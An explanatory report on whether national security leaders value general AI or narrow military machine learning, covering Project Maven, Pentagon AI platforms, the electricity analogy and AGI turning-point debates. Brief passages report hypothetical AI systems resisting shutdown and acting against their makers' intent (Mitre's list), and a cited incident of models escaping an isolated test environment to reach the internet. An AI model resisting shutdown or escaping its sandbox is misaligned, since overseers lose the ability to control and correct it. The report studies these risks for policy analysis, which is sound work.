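# Do national security leaders see general AI as strategically important, or only narrow military machine learning?

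## General AI, narrow machine learning, and how to tell which one leaders value

Heads of government, defence ministers and generals routinely describe artificial intelligence (AI) as vital to national security, but they may not mean the same thing by it. Some mean software that finds vehicles in drone video. Others mean a general technology, comparable to electricity, that makes a whole country richer and more inventive, or a future system that matches people at most mental work. The question is which of these technologies leaders value, and why.

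Leaders' views of AI affect what they fund, protect and regulate. A leader who wants only a better targeting tool will pay for labelled sensor data and for engineers to connect the software to weapons, will guard that one programme, and will regulate it under the rules for weapons. A leader who values AI as a general technology has reason to spend on electricity, chips and universities, and to care how quickly ordinary firms adopt it. A leader who expects machines to match human minds soon will worry about theft of the model and may want the government to test it before release. These policies compete for the same money and can conflict in other ways. For example, secrecy that protects a leading model also slows its spread through the economy.

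### From vehicle detectors to superintelligence

Machine learning is software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It is narrow when its makers train it for one bounded task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give ranking search results and playing chess as civilian examples. A military example is Project Maven, which Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, described as a US programme to automate the analysis of drone video. He pointed out that the underlying task is the same rapid image tagging that software performs on holiday photographs. The South Korean firm Hanwha Aerospace put image recognition into a weapon, the Cheongeom anti-tank missile, which can capture a fixed target without the operator in an emergency. Hanwha trained the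 algorithm on more than 800,000 frames, which Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, calculate is less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed. They doubt that this is enough.

A general-purpose model is a single trained model that people can use for many tasks it was not specifically built for. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are the familiar example. Developers train the model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, then refine it with further training, after which it can summarise a document, translate it or write computer code. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of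 War) has such models in mass use. In December 2025 its secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced GenAI.mil, a platform for all military personnel, civilians and contractors, as Lopez (2025) reported in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Military use was part of the idea by 1997, when Mark Gubrud's definition required systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His is one of many definitions collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, lists eight, from doing most economically valuable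 work to automating nearly all AI research. The choice of definition can greatly change forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the report, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The forecasts are old now, but the 69-year gap came largely from a change of wording. Whether a current frontier model counts as AGI also depends on the definition, so there is no agreed military example, only plans for one.

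Superintelligence, in research usage, is a system far beyond human ability in nearly all domains. It has no military example at all.

### Why two categories no longer suffice

For a long time, "narrow AI" meant any AI that wasn't AGI. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) notes that until very recently every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow. In 2018, Horowitz described a continuum with the Go-playing program AlphaGo at one end and superintelligent AGI at the other. He confined his analysis to narrow applications because he expected those to affect militaries most over the next two decades. A military leader who praised an AI system already in service in 2018 could only have meant narrow machine learning.

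That inference fails for anything a leader has said since about 2023. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that staff were using GenAI.mil for routine work such as writing job descriptions, and that a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time could take five, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) also reported that by April, defence officials had used the platform to create 100,000 agents, which are programs that carry out a task with limited supervision. Ask Sage, another platform for US government staff, offers help with coding, purchasing and data analysis, and vendors advertise language models to intelligence analysts for briefings and draft reports. A single general-purpose model can now write memos, write code and sort intelligence, which makes it far broader than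 a vehicle detector, though on at least some definitions it still falls short of AGI.

To tell whether leaders value general AI, one has to ask why a military bought a system as well as what kind of system it is. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER application runs on a large language model, but it is used to search defence policy documents and find gaps and conflicts among them, which Wood and colleagues call a very narrow use. Similarly, a minister could buy the most general model on the market solely to sort intercepted messages, and it would be misleading to say that this minister values general AI.

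### Three arguments for AI's importance

The special-purpose argument is that AI matters to security mainly through specific military tasks it can do better or faster, such as spotting a vehicle or predicting when an engine will fail. On this view, a country gains by adding AI to its sensors, weapons and staffs, and a rival's better chatbot matters little until someone uses it for a military task.

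According to the capacity-to-innovate argument, AI matters mainly because it raises a country's ability to produce science, technology and wealth, which lead to military strength. The argument rests on a theory of general-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy and keep improving. *Engines of Power* (2021) develops the comparison between AI and electricity for military affairs. The benefits depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, which can be slow. Sarma and colleagues recount that productivity gains from electrifying US factories lagged initial adoption by two to four decades.

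The turning-point argument is that reaching AGI or superintelligence would itself shift the balance of power, perhaps abruptly. The usual explanation is that AI would automate AI research. Each generation of systems would then speed up work on the next, and a small lead would grow before a rival could close it.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its deployment in widely used products and from the point at which it measurably changes economies or geopolitics. The first moment matters most under the turning-point argument, deployment in military units under the special-purpose argument, and change in the wider economy under the capacity-to-innovate argument. A leader can hold more than one of these views. Horowitz called AI "the ultimate enabler", akin to electricity, but still expected its near-term military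 effects to come from narrow applications.

### What words, offices, money and use can show

Speeches and strategies are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest to misread. Leaders give their reasons in them, and whether a document discusses AGI, productivity, or the minutes between detecting a target and hitting it is a clue to what its drafters value. But drafters also want to persuade companies, allies, rivals, and the legislators who vote on budgets, and they can make large claims without having to act on them. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He did not specify what kind of AI he meant, although the remark sounds like the turning-point argument. Horowitz opened his article with it, then asked how far US military rhetoric about AI matched US investment.

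Creating an office is a stronger commitment, since senior people have to give it their time. In the fiscal 2026 defense act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose duties include planning for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The Pentagon's deputy secretary leads it with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's second most senior military officer, and it must meet at least quarterly, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. This is good evidence that legislators thought AGI deserved attention at that level, but much weaker evidence of what the officers who have to attend think. The section gives the committee no money of its own, and the Pentagon has failed to carry out such orders on time before. Congress told the defense secretary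 to define AI by 13 August 2019, but Aftergood's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security, and More from CRS* (2019) reported that December that this had not happened.

Budgets are harder to fake than statements because they force choices. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested close to $30 billion for its AI Arsenal initiative, to pay for AI supercomputers and modernise the military's computing infrastructure. A request that large suggests serious interest in AI, but it doesn't make the motive clear, because engineers can use the same data centre to train a vehicle detector or to run a frontier model. The request is also not yet an appropriation. And a defence budget leaves out spending by private companies and civilian agencies, which matters more than military spending if the capacity-to-innovate argument is right.

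The systems an organisation uses are the best guide to what it finds practical today. DefenseScoop quotes Michael as saying that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people use AI every day. That count does not measure how much their work depends on AI, and people with access to a tool may not rely on it. Soon after GenAI.mil appeared, for example, one senior enlisted leader told DefenseScoop that he had decided not to use it for now, and that other troops he knew were wary of it. Evidence from current use is also biased towards the present, because even a leader wholly convinced by the turning-point argument can field only systems that already exist.

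### Where readings go wrong

In US policy documents, "AI" can mean either narrow machine learning or general AI. Congress gave the term five definitions in the defence act for fiscal 2019, one of which covers any artificial system that can "learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets" (Stanford Law School, *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy*, 2019). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) read the wording as apparently meant to cover both narrow AI and AGI. The steering committee's founding text still relies on those definitions, and it names AGI without defining it. Since September 2026, US agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" for whatever US law defines as AI (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026), so the phrase in an American document doesn't show that its drafters mean superintelligence.

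Speakers also shift between meanings of "AI". In a single appearance, Michael used the term for drafting job descriptions, choosing the best moment to hit a target that people had already selected, and the physics and simulation behind a new weapon. The strike timing fits the special-purpose argument, while the weapon design is closer to the capacity to innovate. Wood and colleagues would avoid the term where possible and name the system and its use instead, which is good advice for anyone reading a strategy.

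Secrecy distorts the public record, and outsiders cannot tell in which direction. The steering committee must send Congress an unclassified report by 31 January 2027, but the report may include a classified annex. Wood and colleagues admit that discussing some military systems takes "educated guesswork". A ministry's lack of a public AGI plan is therefore only weak evidence that it has no plan.

Officials within the Pentagon or the White House don't all hold the same view. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come and how dangerous it is. In wargames in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. An official's speech is evidence of that official's views, and of the government's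 position only to the extent that budgets and orders follow it.

### One sentence, three readings

National strategies contain sentences like this invented one: "The nation that leads in AI will hold the decisive advantage of this century, and our armed forces and our economy must be first to secure it."

An officer who holds the special-purpose argument can read "decisive advantage" as finding and striking targets faster than the enemy. An economist in the finance ministry will think of growth and research, which then lead to military strength. Someone who expects AGI within a few years will take "first" literally, as winning a race with a finish line. Because all three could sign the document, telling which of them drafted it requires further evidence of the following kinds.

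| Argument | Words | Offices | Money | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose | Named military tasks, with measures of success | Programme offices inside the services and commands | Sensors, labelled data, integration with weapons | Tools fitted to particular missions |
| Capacity-to-innovate | Productivity, science, skills, adoption by industry | Civilian ministries in the lead | Research, electricity, training, shared computing | Wide uptake in laboratories, factories and offices |
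| Turning-point | AGI or superintelligence by name, with a definition and a time frame | A unit that tracks progress towards AGI at home and abroad | Very large training runs, protection of models against theft | Little to see yet beyond exercises and contingency plans |

Some items, especially large data centres, could fit in more than one row, so trade-offs separate the readings better than any single purchase. A government that accepts slower adoption by its own industry to protect its best models from theft is probably acting on the turning-point argument. One that gives scarce chips to civilian laboratories before the armed forces is relying on the capacity to innovate. A defence ministry that cuts long-range research to field more target-recognition software this year values the particular task most, regardless of what is in its strategy document.

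## Why general AI might matter to national power, and the case against

Software that finds tanks has an obvious military use, but it is less obvious why armed forces should care how quickly insurers and furniture makers adopt AI. The fullest answer is in *Engines of Power*, where Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe complain that most work on AI and war treats AI as a fairly narrow advance, like nuclear weapons or the aircraft carrier. Scholars often call AI the new electricity but then write about autonomous weapons. Ding and Dafoe take the comparison seriously and study how electricity affected armed forces, mainly from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War.

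### What electricity did to armies and navies

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads widely, keeps improving, and delivers its full benefits only after the technologies around it change. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor, for example, saved little energy. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and reorganised production. Aircraft engines don't qualify because they have few uses, however much they improve. Ding and Dafoe point out that militaries went through "computerisation", but that there is no equivalent word for aircraft engines.

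They derive three propositions about military power from this. The effects of such a technology should be broad, because it improves many military activities at once. Some should come through civilian industry, which becomes more productive and so can supply more and better weapons. The largest effects should arrive late.

Electricity had broader effects than people at the time expected. Commentators looked for a war-winning weapon. One predicted electric rays of destruction in 1896, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring peace to the world. Armed forces instead got searchlights, telephones, wireless telegraphy and electrically fired guns. On the dreadnought, the new battleship of the period, electrical communications and rangefinders let officers direct heavy guns centrally and at long range. The British used radio intelligence to track German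 submarines, and their codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States.

Electricity also contributed to military power by raising industrial productivity, an effect that a list of electrical weapons would miss. Electric motors made mass production possible, and by the First World War fighting power increasingly depended on civilian firms' ability to make standard weapons in large numbers. The US War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in key industrial centres to reserve it for arms production. In the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 planes, more than Britain and Germany combined.

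This took decades, in the armed forces as well as in factories. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Skilled people were also scarce. In the years leading up to 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, when civilians with similar skills could make about $100.

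To find out who gained most, Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia. The Russian military sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms. Its electric mines were good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them in 1877, and it pioneered radio jamming in combat in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign suppliers for transformers and measuring instruments, and the First World War cut off those supplies. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Russian army lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt its messages. The Germans learned its marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

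Russia was poorer than Britain in general, so electricity might have had nothing to do with it. Ding and Dafoe therefore looked at submarines, which needed only a small group of specialists. Russia did much better there. British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in the Baltic, and Russia's Bars class sank eight in 1916 and 1917. The comparison is clever but imperfect, since submarines of the time relied on electric batteries under water. A single lost battle also has many causes. Ding and Dafoe cite firmer support for the broader claim that countries with productive economies fight better, in Michael Beckley's work on hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987.

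Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support than in weapons. They date the current wave to the early 2010s, so if AI follows electricity's timetable of about four decades, its largest military effects would come around the 2050s. This date is the weakest part of the argument. An office can start using a language model in an afternoon on computers it already owns, whereas a factory had to install wiring and motors to use electricity, and GenAI.mil caught on at the Pentagon within months. But lack of access was only part of the delay with earlier technologies. The navy's officers had access to radios for years before they changed how they commanded ships, and software that is easy to adopt does not shorten disputes over how to command.

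### Adoption against invention

A technology can be important without needing a head of government's attention. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) propose that how strategic an asset is depends on three factors multiplied together: its importance to the economy or the military, the benefits or risks that firms and individual military services don't take into account, and how much those effects favour one nation over its rivals. Machine guns matter in war, but they score low because an army can usually buy them. Electricity scored high between 1890 and 1920 because its benefits spread so widely that no single firm or service had reason to invest enough.

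General AI may strengthen a country's military indirectly, by growing the economy that funds it. An air force won't pay to retrain accountants to use AI, even if the resulting growth would one day buy it more aircraft, so someone above the air force has to care. The most doubtful part of this argument is the assumption that the benefits stay in the country, because a company that publishes its research or lets anyone download its model also helps rival countries.

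Horowitz made this uncertainty central to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He argued that if military AI closely resembles commercial AI, other countries will copy it quickly and a leader will gain little from being first, but that the lead will last if military AI depends on secret military research or on computing power that few can afford. Software to coordinate a whole battle at machine speed, for example, may have no civilian counterpart to copy. Ding and Dafoe disagree that a leader would gain little if military AI resembled commercial AI. They argue that a country that copies one application has not adopted the technology, just as owning a dynamo did not electrify the Russian army. They therefore expect AI to strengthen militaries that can draw on a large civilian AI industry.

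Both sides are partly right, because models spread fast but the engineers, data and habits needed to use them well spread much more slowly. On the speed of models, Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, contrasts the three years it took to follow the hydrogen bomb with the roughly three months the Chinese company DeepSeek needed to follow a leading American model.

No one disputes that adoption matters. Horowitz's example is the aircraft carrier. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but its commanders loved battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for their guns. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield and changed naval war.

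Ding objects to current policy because he thinks leaders have not absorbed this lesson. In an interview with The Wire China about his 2024 book, he divided technological change into invention, innovation (the first practical application) and diffusion, and complained that most analysis stops at innovation. Between 1870 and 1914 the United States was far from the scientific frontier, but it overtook Britain partly because its firms adopted interchangeable parts more eagerly than anyone else, in everything from sewing machines to bicycles.

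Japan's experience shows that leaders can misjudge which country is ahead if they watch only export figures. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book, that the US policy establishment feared in the 1980s that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the world's leading economy. Japanese firms did win those markets, but Japan was slow to use computers in the rest of its economy. Even in 2000–05, the United States had nearly twice as many computers per head.

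Ding applied the same measure to China and ranked it around the world's top ten in capacity to innovate but nearer the 40s in capacity to diffuse new technology. He counted 29 Chinese universities with at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, against 159 in the United States. This count is a rough proxy for the supply of ordinary engineers, and it predates models that can do a good deal of their work. If firms in inland provinces can get competent programming help from a model, a shortage of graduates may hold China back less than it held Japan back. Ding's general point about diffusion still holds, though, and others now make it. A 2026 podcast from RAND, the US research organisation, suggested that the countries that thrive may be those best able to absorb AI's shocks as a society, not simply those with the best models.

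### When faster growth overtakes a better weapon

Even a leader who accepts all of this might reasonably buy the targeting tool. A simple calculation shows why.

Suppose a special-purpose system raises a country's military effectiveness once, by a share *e*. A general technology gives no immediate boost but adds *d* to yearly growth. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the country's power would otherwise stay flat at 1. With the special-purpose system it jumps to 1 + *e* and stays there. With the general technology it reaches (1 + *d*)^*t* after *t* years. The two are equal when

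*t* = ln(1 + *e*) / ln(1 + *d*).

The table below shows how long the general technology takes to overtake a special-purpose system that adds 20%. The last column adds a ten-year wait before growth picks up, as the history of electricity would suggest.

| Extra growth per year (*d*) | Years to overtake, if growth rises at once | Years to overtake, after a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.3 | 28.3 |
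| 5% | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 11.9 |

Short horizons favour narrow tools unless AI speeds up growth sharply and soon. A defence minister who fears a war within five years should buy the targeting system if AI adds one percentage point to growth, and even if it adds ten points after a ten-year delay. One point would be a large increase, since rich economies usually grow by about two per cent a year. For a minister planning for 2050, general AI is the better choice in nearly every row.

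The example assumes that military power is proportional to economic output. This favours the general technology, because governments may choose not to spend new wealth on defence, and factories take time to convert. The example also assumes that rivals copy nothing. If they copy the targeting system after three years, its advantage disappears. But they may adopt the general technology too, and then the advantage depends only on the difference in growth. A country that gains five points a year while its rival gains four needs about 19 years to make up the 20%, rather than 3.7. This illustrates Ding's argument that when everyone has access to AI, the advantage comes from adopting it faster.

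Some narrow tools also improve performance by far more than 20%. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk that average Ukrainian pilots of small attack drones hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20% of the time, partly because of jamming. When AI guided the drone over the last few hundred metres, the hit rate rose above 80%, after about half an hour's training. Five percentage points of extra annual growth would take about 28 years to produce a similar fourfold gain. The gain to the whole army is much smaller, because it relies on more than one type of drone. Still, the guidance software is more useful to Ukrainian commanders now than the prospect of faster economic growth.

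### Why reaching AGI might be a turning point

People who hold the turning-point argument think such calculations miss the most important possibility, that growth in capability stops being gradual. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine. In this doctrine, automated AI research turns a small lead into a large one, and the leader then uses its AI to design and operate new weapons and becomes able to disarm its rivals with little harm to itself. The conclusion holds only if every step does and the winner keeps control of its own AI. Under the rival "replacement doctrine", AI takes over many human tasks but never gives one country the means to prevail over all the others.

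The best-known list of what could go wrong comes from RAND. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, written as Senate testimony and based on a paper with his colleague Joel Predd, asks what Washington would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of people, at the touch of a button. He sees five problems:

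1. *Wonder weapons.* AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon. Mitre's example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back in kind.
2. *Systemic shifts.* AGI might change the terms of military competition without any single weapon, for instance by helping those who hide against those who search, or large numbers against precision. The advantage would go to the country that adopts it best.
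3. *Empowered nonexperts.* A model might act as a "malicious mentor" and explain to an amateur how to make a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware. Knowing how is not the same as building one, but AI agents may help with some of the building too.
4. *Artificial entities.* An AGI might act on its own in ways its makers did not intend, and in the extreme case resist people who try to turn it off.
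5. *Instability.* The race for AGI might itself cause a conflict. Governments could act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve, whether or not the belief is correct.

Of the problems on the list, only the wonder weapon is a turning point in the strict sense. The systemic shift is much closer to Ding's view, and Mitre cites Horowitz's work on military innovation to support it. Instability doesn't require AGI to be possible, because a mistaken belief that it is possible would be enough. The list is therefore more robust than the dominance doctrine, because a leader can doubt that anyone will ever win an AI race and still have several reasons to take general AI seriously.

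In a talk that June, Mitre stressed that progress on one of these problems could unintentionally worsen another, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For example, a government that races to get the wonder weapon first gives its rivals more reason to panic. Mitre wants officials to understand the technology, let military operators experiment with it on adequate computers, and plan for surprises such as a loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead.

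*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They also argue that if AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country can turn capital into labour, and its power will depend on how many advanced chips it has as well as on how good its models are.

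They describe two degrees of military danger. A country might gain weapons that let it subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon able to destroy a state's critical infrastructure. Or it might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, by finding every nuclear submarine and mobile missile launcher or by building a missile defence that works. Rivals would then be unable to retaliate. All of these capabilities are hypothetical, and some, such as finding every submarine, would need new sensors in the water as well as advanced software.

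They oppose a crash programme to build superintelligence before any rival does, which a US congressional advisory commission had proposed. They argue that satellites would easily spot the site, and that China would act rather than wait because it would see the project as a threat to its survival, whether the project succeeded or ran out of control.

Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to dominate AI should expect rivals to disable its project. Rivals could start by spying, then secretly tamper with the model's training, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb it as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists because data centres are hard to protect, and building one underground could take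 three to five times as long. They want governments to make the threat safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections. The strategy also includes keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and making more chips and drones at home.

Horowitz doubts the reasoning behind such attacks. When ChinaTalk asked him whether China might strike the United States to stop it from reaching AGI, he replied that this assumes AGI is a finish line, that coming second is worthless, and that the attacker can see the rival's progress clearly enough to know what to hit and when. He thinks all three assumptions could well be wrong, and that a leader with even slight doubts would rather try to catch up than start a war with a nuclear power. He was talking about a surprise attack, and covert sabotage carries much less risk. But he also warns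 against assuming that sabotage is easy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, was very hard to carry out.

The most serious problem seems to be the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress. A missile launch is visible from space, but a training run that will produce a dangerous model looks much like one that will produce a better office assistant, which is presumably why Hendrycks and colleagues put so much weight on inspections. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) offer a less demanding alternative that suits a government that cannot tell how close anyone is to general AI. They would have the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

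### What the critics get right

The bluntest objection is *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It praises the White House's AI Action Plan for not using the term AGI. It argues that nobody has defined AGI clearly, and that talk of its imminent arrival mainly brings AI companies more users, data and revenue. It also argues that the country lacks careful, evidence-based policy for putting AI to use.

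Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the AGI threshold unknown and "potentially unknowable", but expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and militaries whether or not a company crosses it. This is the better position. CNAS is right that AGI makes a poor trigger for a law or a war plan, because officials could argue for years about whether it had arrived. But governments can plan for specific capabilities, such as breaking into a defended network or running AI research without people, without settling that argument. CNAS's later work supports this. Its researchers have urged Washington to heed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and their warning is serious whether or not those models count as AGI.

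Jon Lindsay (2025), who studies military technology at Georgia Tech, objects to the whole way of thinking in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He compares predictions of AGI to religious prophecies of the end times, and notes that AI companies and defence contractors both profit from them. He also accuses Henry Kissinger, Schmidt and others of contradicting themselves in Kissinger's last book, where they predict that AI will leave leaders unable to trust their best intelligence but will also kill with very little uncertainty. That charge is a little unfair, because one of the passages he quotes presents loss of control and rule by a single victor as alternatives, which is how people normally write about an uncertain future.

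Lindsay's main argument is that war still depends on human judgment. Soldiers observe, orient themselves, decide and act. Sensors now do much of the observing, automated weapons can do much of the acting, and AI can fill in missing data by prediction. But Lindsay thinks deciding what a war is for and which risks are worth taking is as much a human task now as it was in the Bronze Age. He puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero. He worries more about ordinary failures, such as leaders who start wars because they overestimate their AI, officers who lose the habit of reading and thinking, and a financial crash when AI disappoints investors.

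Lindsay is persuasive on politics. The dominance doctrine passes quickly over the steps between having a superior AI and ruling the world. A president would have to trust the machine's plan, persuade the armed forces to follow it and hope that a nuclear-armed enemy gives in. Lindsay's forecast is much weaker. It depends on a very strict definition of general AI, a single system that exceeds people in all areas, and on the idea that computers don't care about anything. But a system can find the flaws in an enemy's air defence network without caring about anything. Lindsay also describes language models as machines for producing plausible text, which by the end of 2026 is a poor description of models that prove long-open mathematical theorems and complete software projects on their own. The ordinary failures he describes still deserve attention, and better models could make some of them worse,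 since people check a reliable adviser less often.

The strongest objection to the turning-point argument is that making a breakthrough doesn't guarantee adopting it. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that AGI would matter as a finish line only if being first brought a clear advantage over being a fast follower, which he thought unlikely. He later served in the Biden administration's Pentagon, and told ChinaTalk that he worries about American companies making the breakthroughs while bureaucracy, the budget system and relations with Congress hold up the US government. China might then benefit sooner even if it made the breakthroughs later. The US military has been slow to adopt new technology before. The Navy had a prototype drone that took off from and landed on carriers by itself, but instead of developing it into an armed, stealthy drone, it bought a refuelling drone to support its piloted jets.

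This objection holds for most of what armed forces do. A submarine designed by a superintelligent AI would still need a shipyard, a trained crew and commanders willing to deploy it. The objection is weaker against the two cases that matter most to the turning-point argument, automated AI research and cyberattacks. A company that automates AI research adopts the technology in its own offices and doesn't have to persuade the military. A cyberattack needs only a small team and some computers, so an intelligence agency could use a breakthrough within weeks.

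At the end of 2026, the evidence is mixed. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, although people still direct the work, so the first step of the dominance doctrine no longer seems far-fetched. But no country has shown that it can turn a lead in AI into the power to disarm a rival. Leaders would take a large risk by betting everything on that step or by making no plans for it. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) recommends preparing for sudden change whether one is bullish or bearish about the technology, which is sensible as long as the preparations don't take money from the slower work of getting people to use it.

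## Project Maven: from labelling drone video to running targeting

Project Maven began as an attempt to spare analysts from watching drone video, and its software helped US forces choose targets in Iran in 2026. It is the strongest evidence that military leaders value AI for particular tasks. The Pentagon founded it for that one job, extended it to related jobs, and has praised it mainly for how quickly it helps people find and hit targets.

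### One job and 38 kinds of object

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up the project on 26 April 2017 with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the new team to automate some or all of the analysis of drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. The team was to organise data labelling, obtain algorithms and computers, and fit the results into existing military systems in 90-day sprints. Its first algorithms would detect objects, classify them and alert analysts. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team started with six members, and its technology was soon used against Islamic State.

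The armed forces had far more video than their staff could watch. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. In 2022 an executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

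To build a detector, people go through recorded frames, draw a box around each object of interest and label it, for example as a truck. Engineers then run the frames through a neural network, which predicts where the boxes should go and what is in them. A training program measures how far the predictions are from the human labels and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. Once trained, the network takes in new frames and produces boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The software shows an analyst only the boxes that score above a chosen threshold.

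The analyst is still necessary, because most of what a drone films is not a target. Suppose that one image in 1,000 contains a missile launcher, and that a detector flags 90% of the images with launchers and 1% of those without. In 100,000 images, it will find 90 of the 100 launchers and raise 999 false alarms. Only about one flag in twelve is correct. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more launchers.

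Such a detector is a clear example of narrow machine learning because it can recognise only the classes that people labelled. There were 38 in 2017, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel in charge, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Detectors can also be fragile. Soldiers interviewed for Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) said that one algorithm got worse when the weather changed and they had to work with its developers to improve it.

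Work and Cukor had ambitions beyond Maven's first task. Work wanted similar technology in other areas of defence intelligence, and Cukor expected AI to affect every area. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China that the memo defined Maven very narrowly but that the Pentagon's aim was to make AI central to how America makes war. However, a military could do that with many narrow tools rather than general AI.

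The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy gives little indication of which kind of AI leaders valued, because its definition covers both a vehicle detector and AGI. It defined AI as machines' ability to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon created that year to spread AI through the department, used the same definition. The centre's early projects are more informative because they were narrow, such as predicting when helicopter parts would fail and helping with disaster relief. The Pentagon later merged the centre and Maven into its Chief Digital and AI Office, which was fully operational in 2022 (Vincent, 2025, *An early look at the Pentagon’s plan to deliver AI at scale*).

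### From detector to targeting system

Finding a truck in a video is only the first step in a strike. Someone has to confirm what it is, check where friendly forces and civilians are, find an aircraft or gun within range, and get permission. Analysts used to do much of this by moving information between separate systems, sometimes on paper. Cukor said this year that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

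The Army's 18th Airborne Corps turned Maven into the Maven Smart System, a tool for the whole targeting process, through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. By then Google, an early partner, had left the project after protests by its employees, and the data company Palantir had become the main contractor. In the exercises, soldiers practised everything from finding a target to firing live rounds at it, while developers from at least 21 companies improved the software in 90-day cycles. Probasco found that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the work, judged it by how efficient targeting became rather than by whether the developers met their software milestones.

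With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the best evidence for Maven's value because it compares the staff needed for similar output, but it comes from exercises, in which the corps faced no enemy fire.

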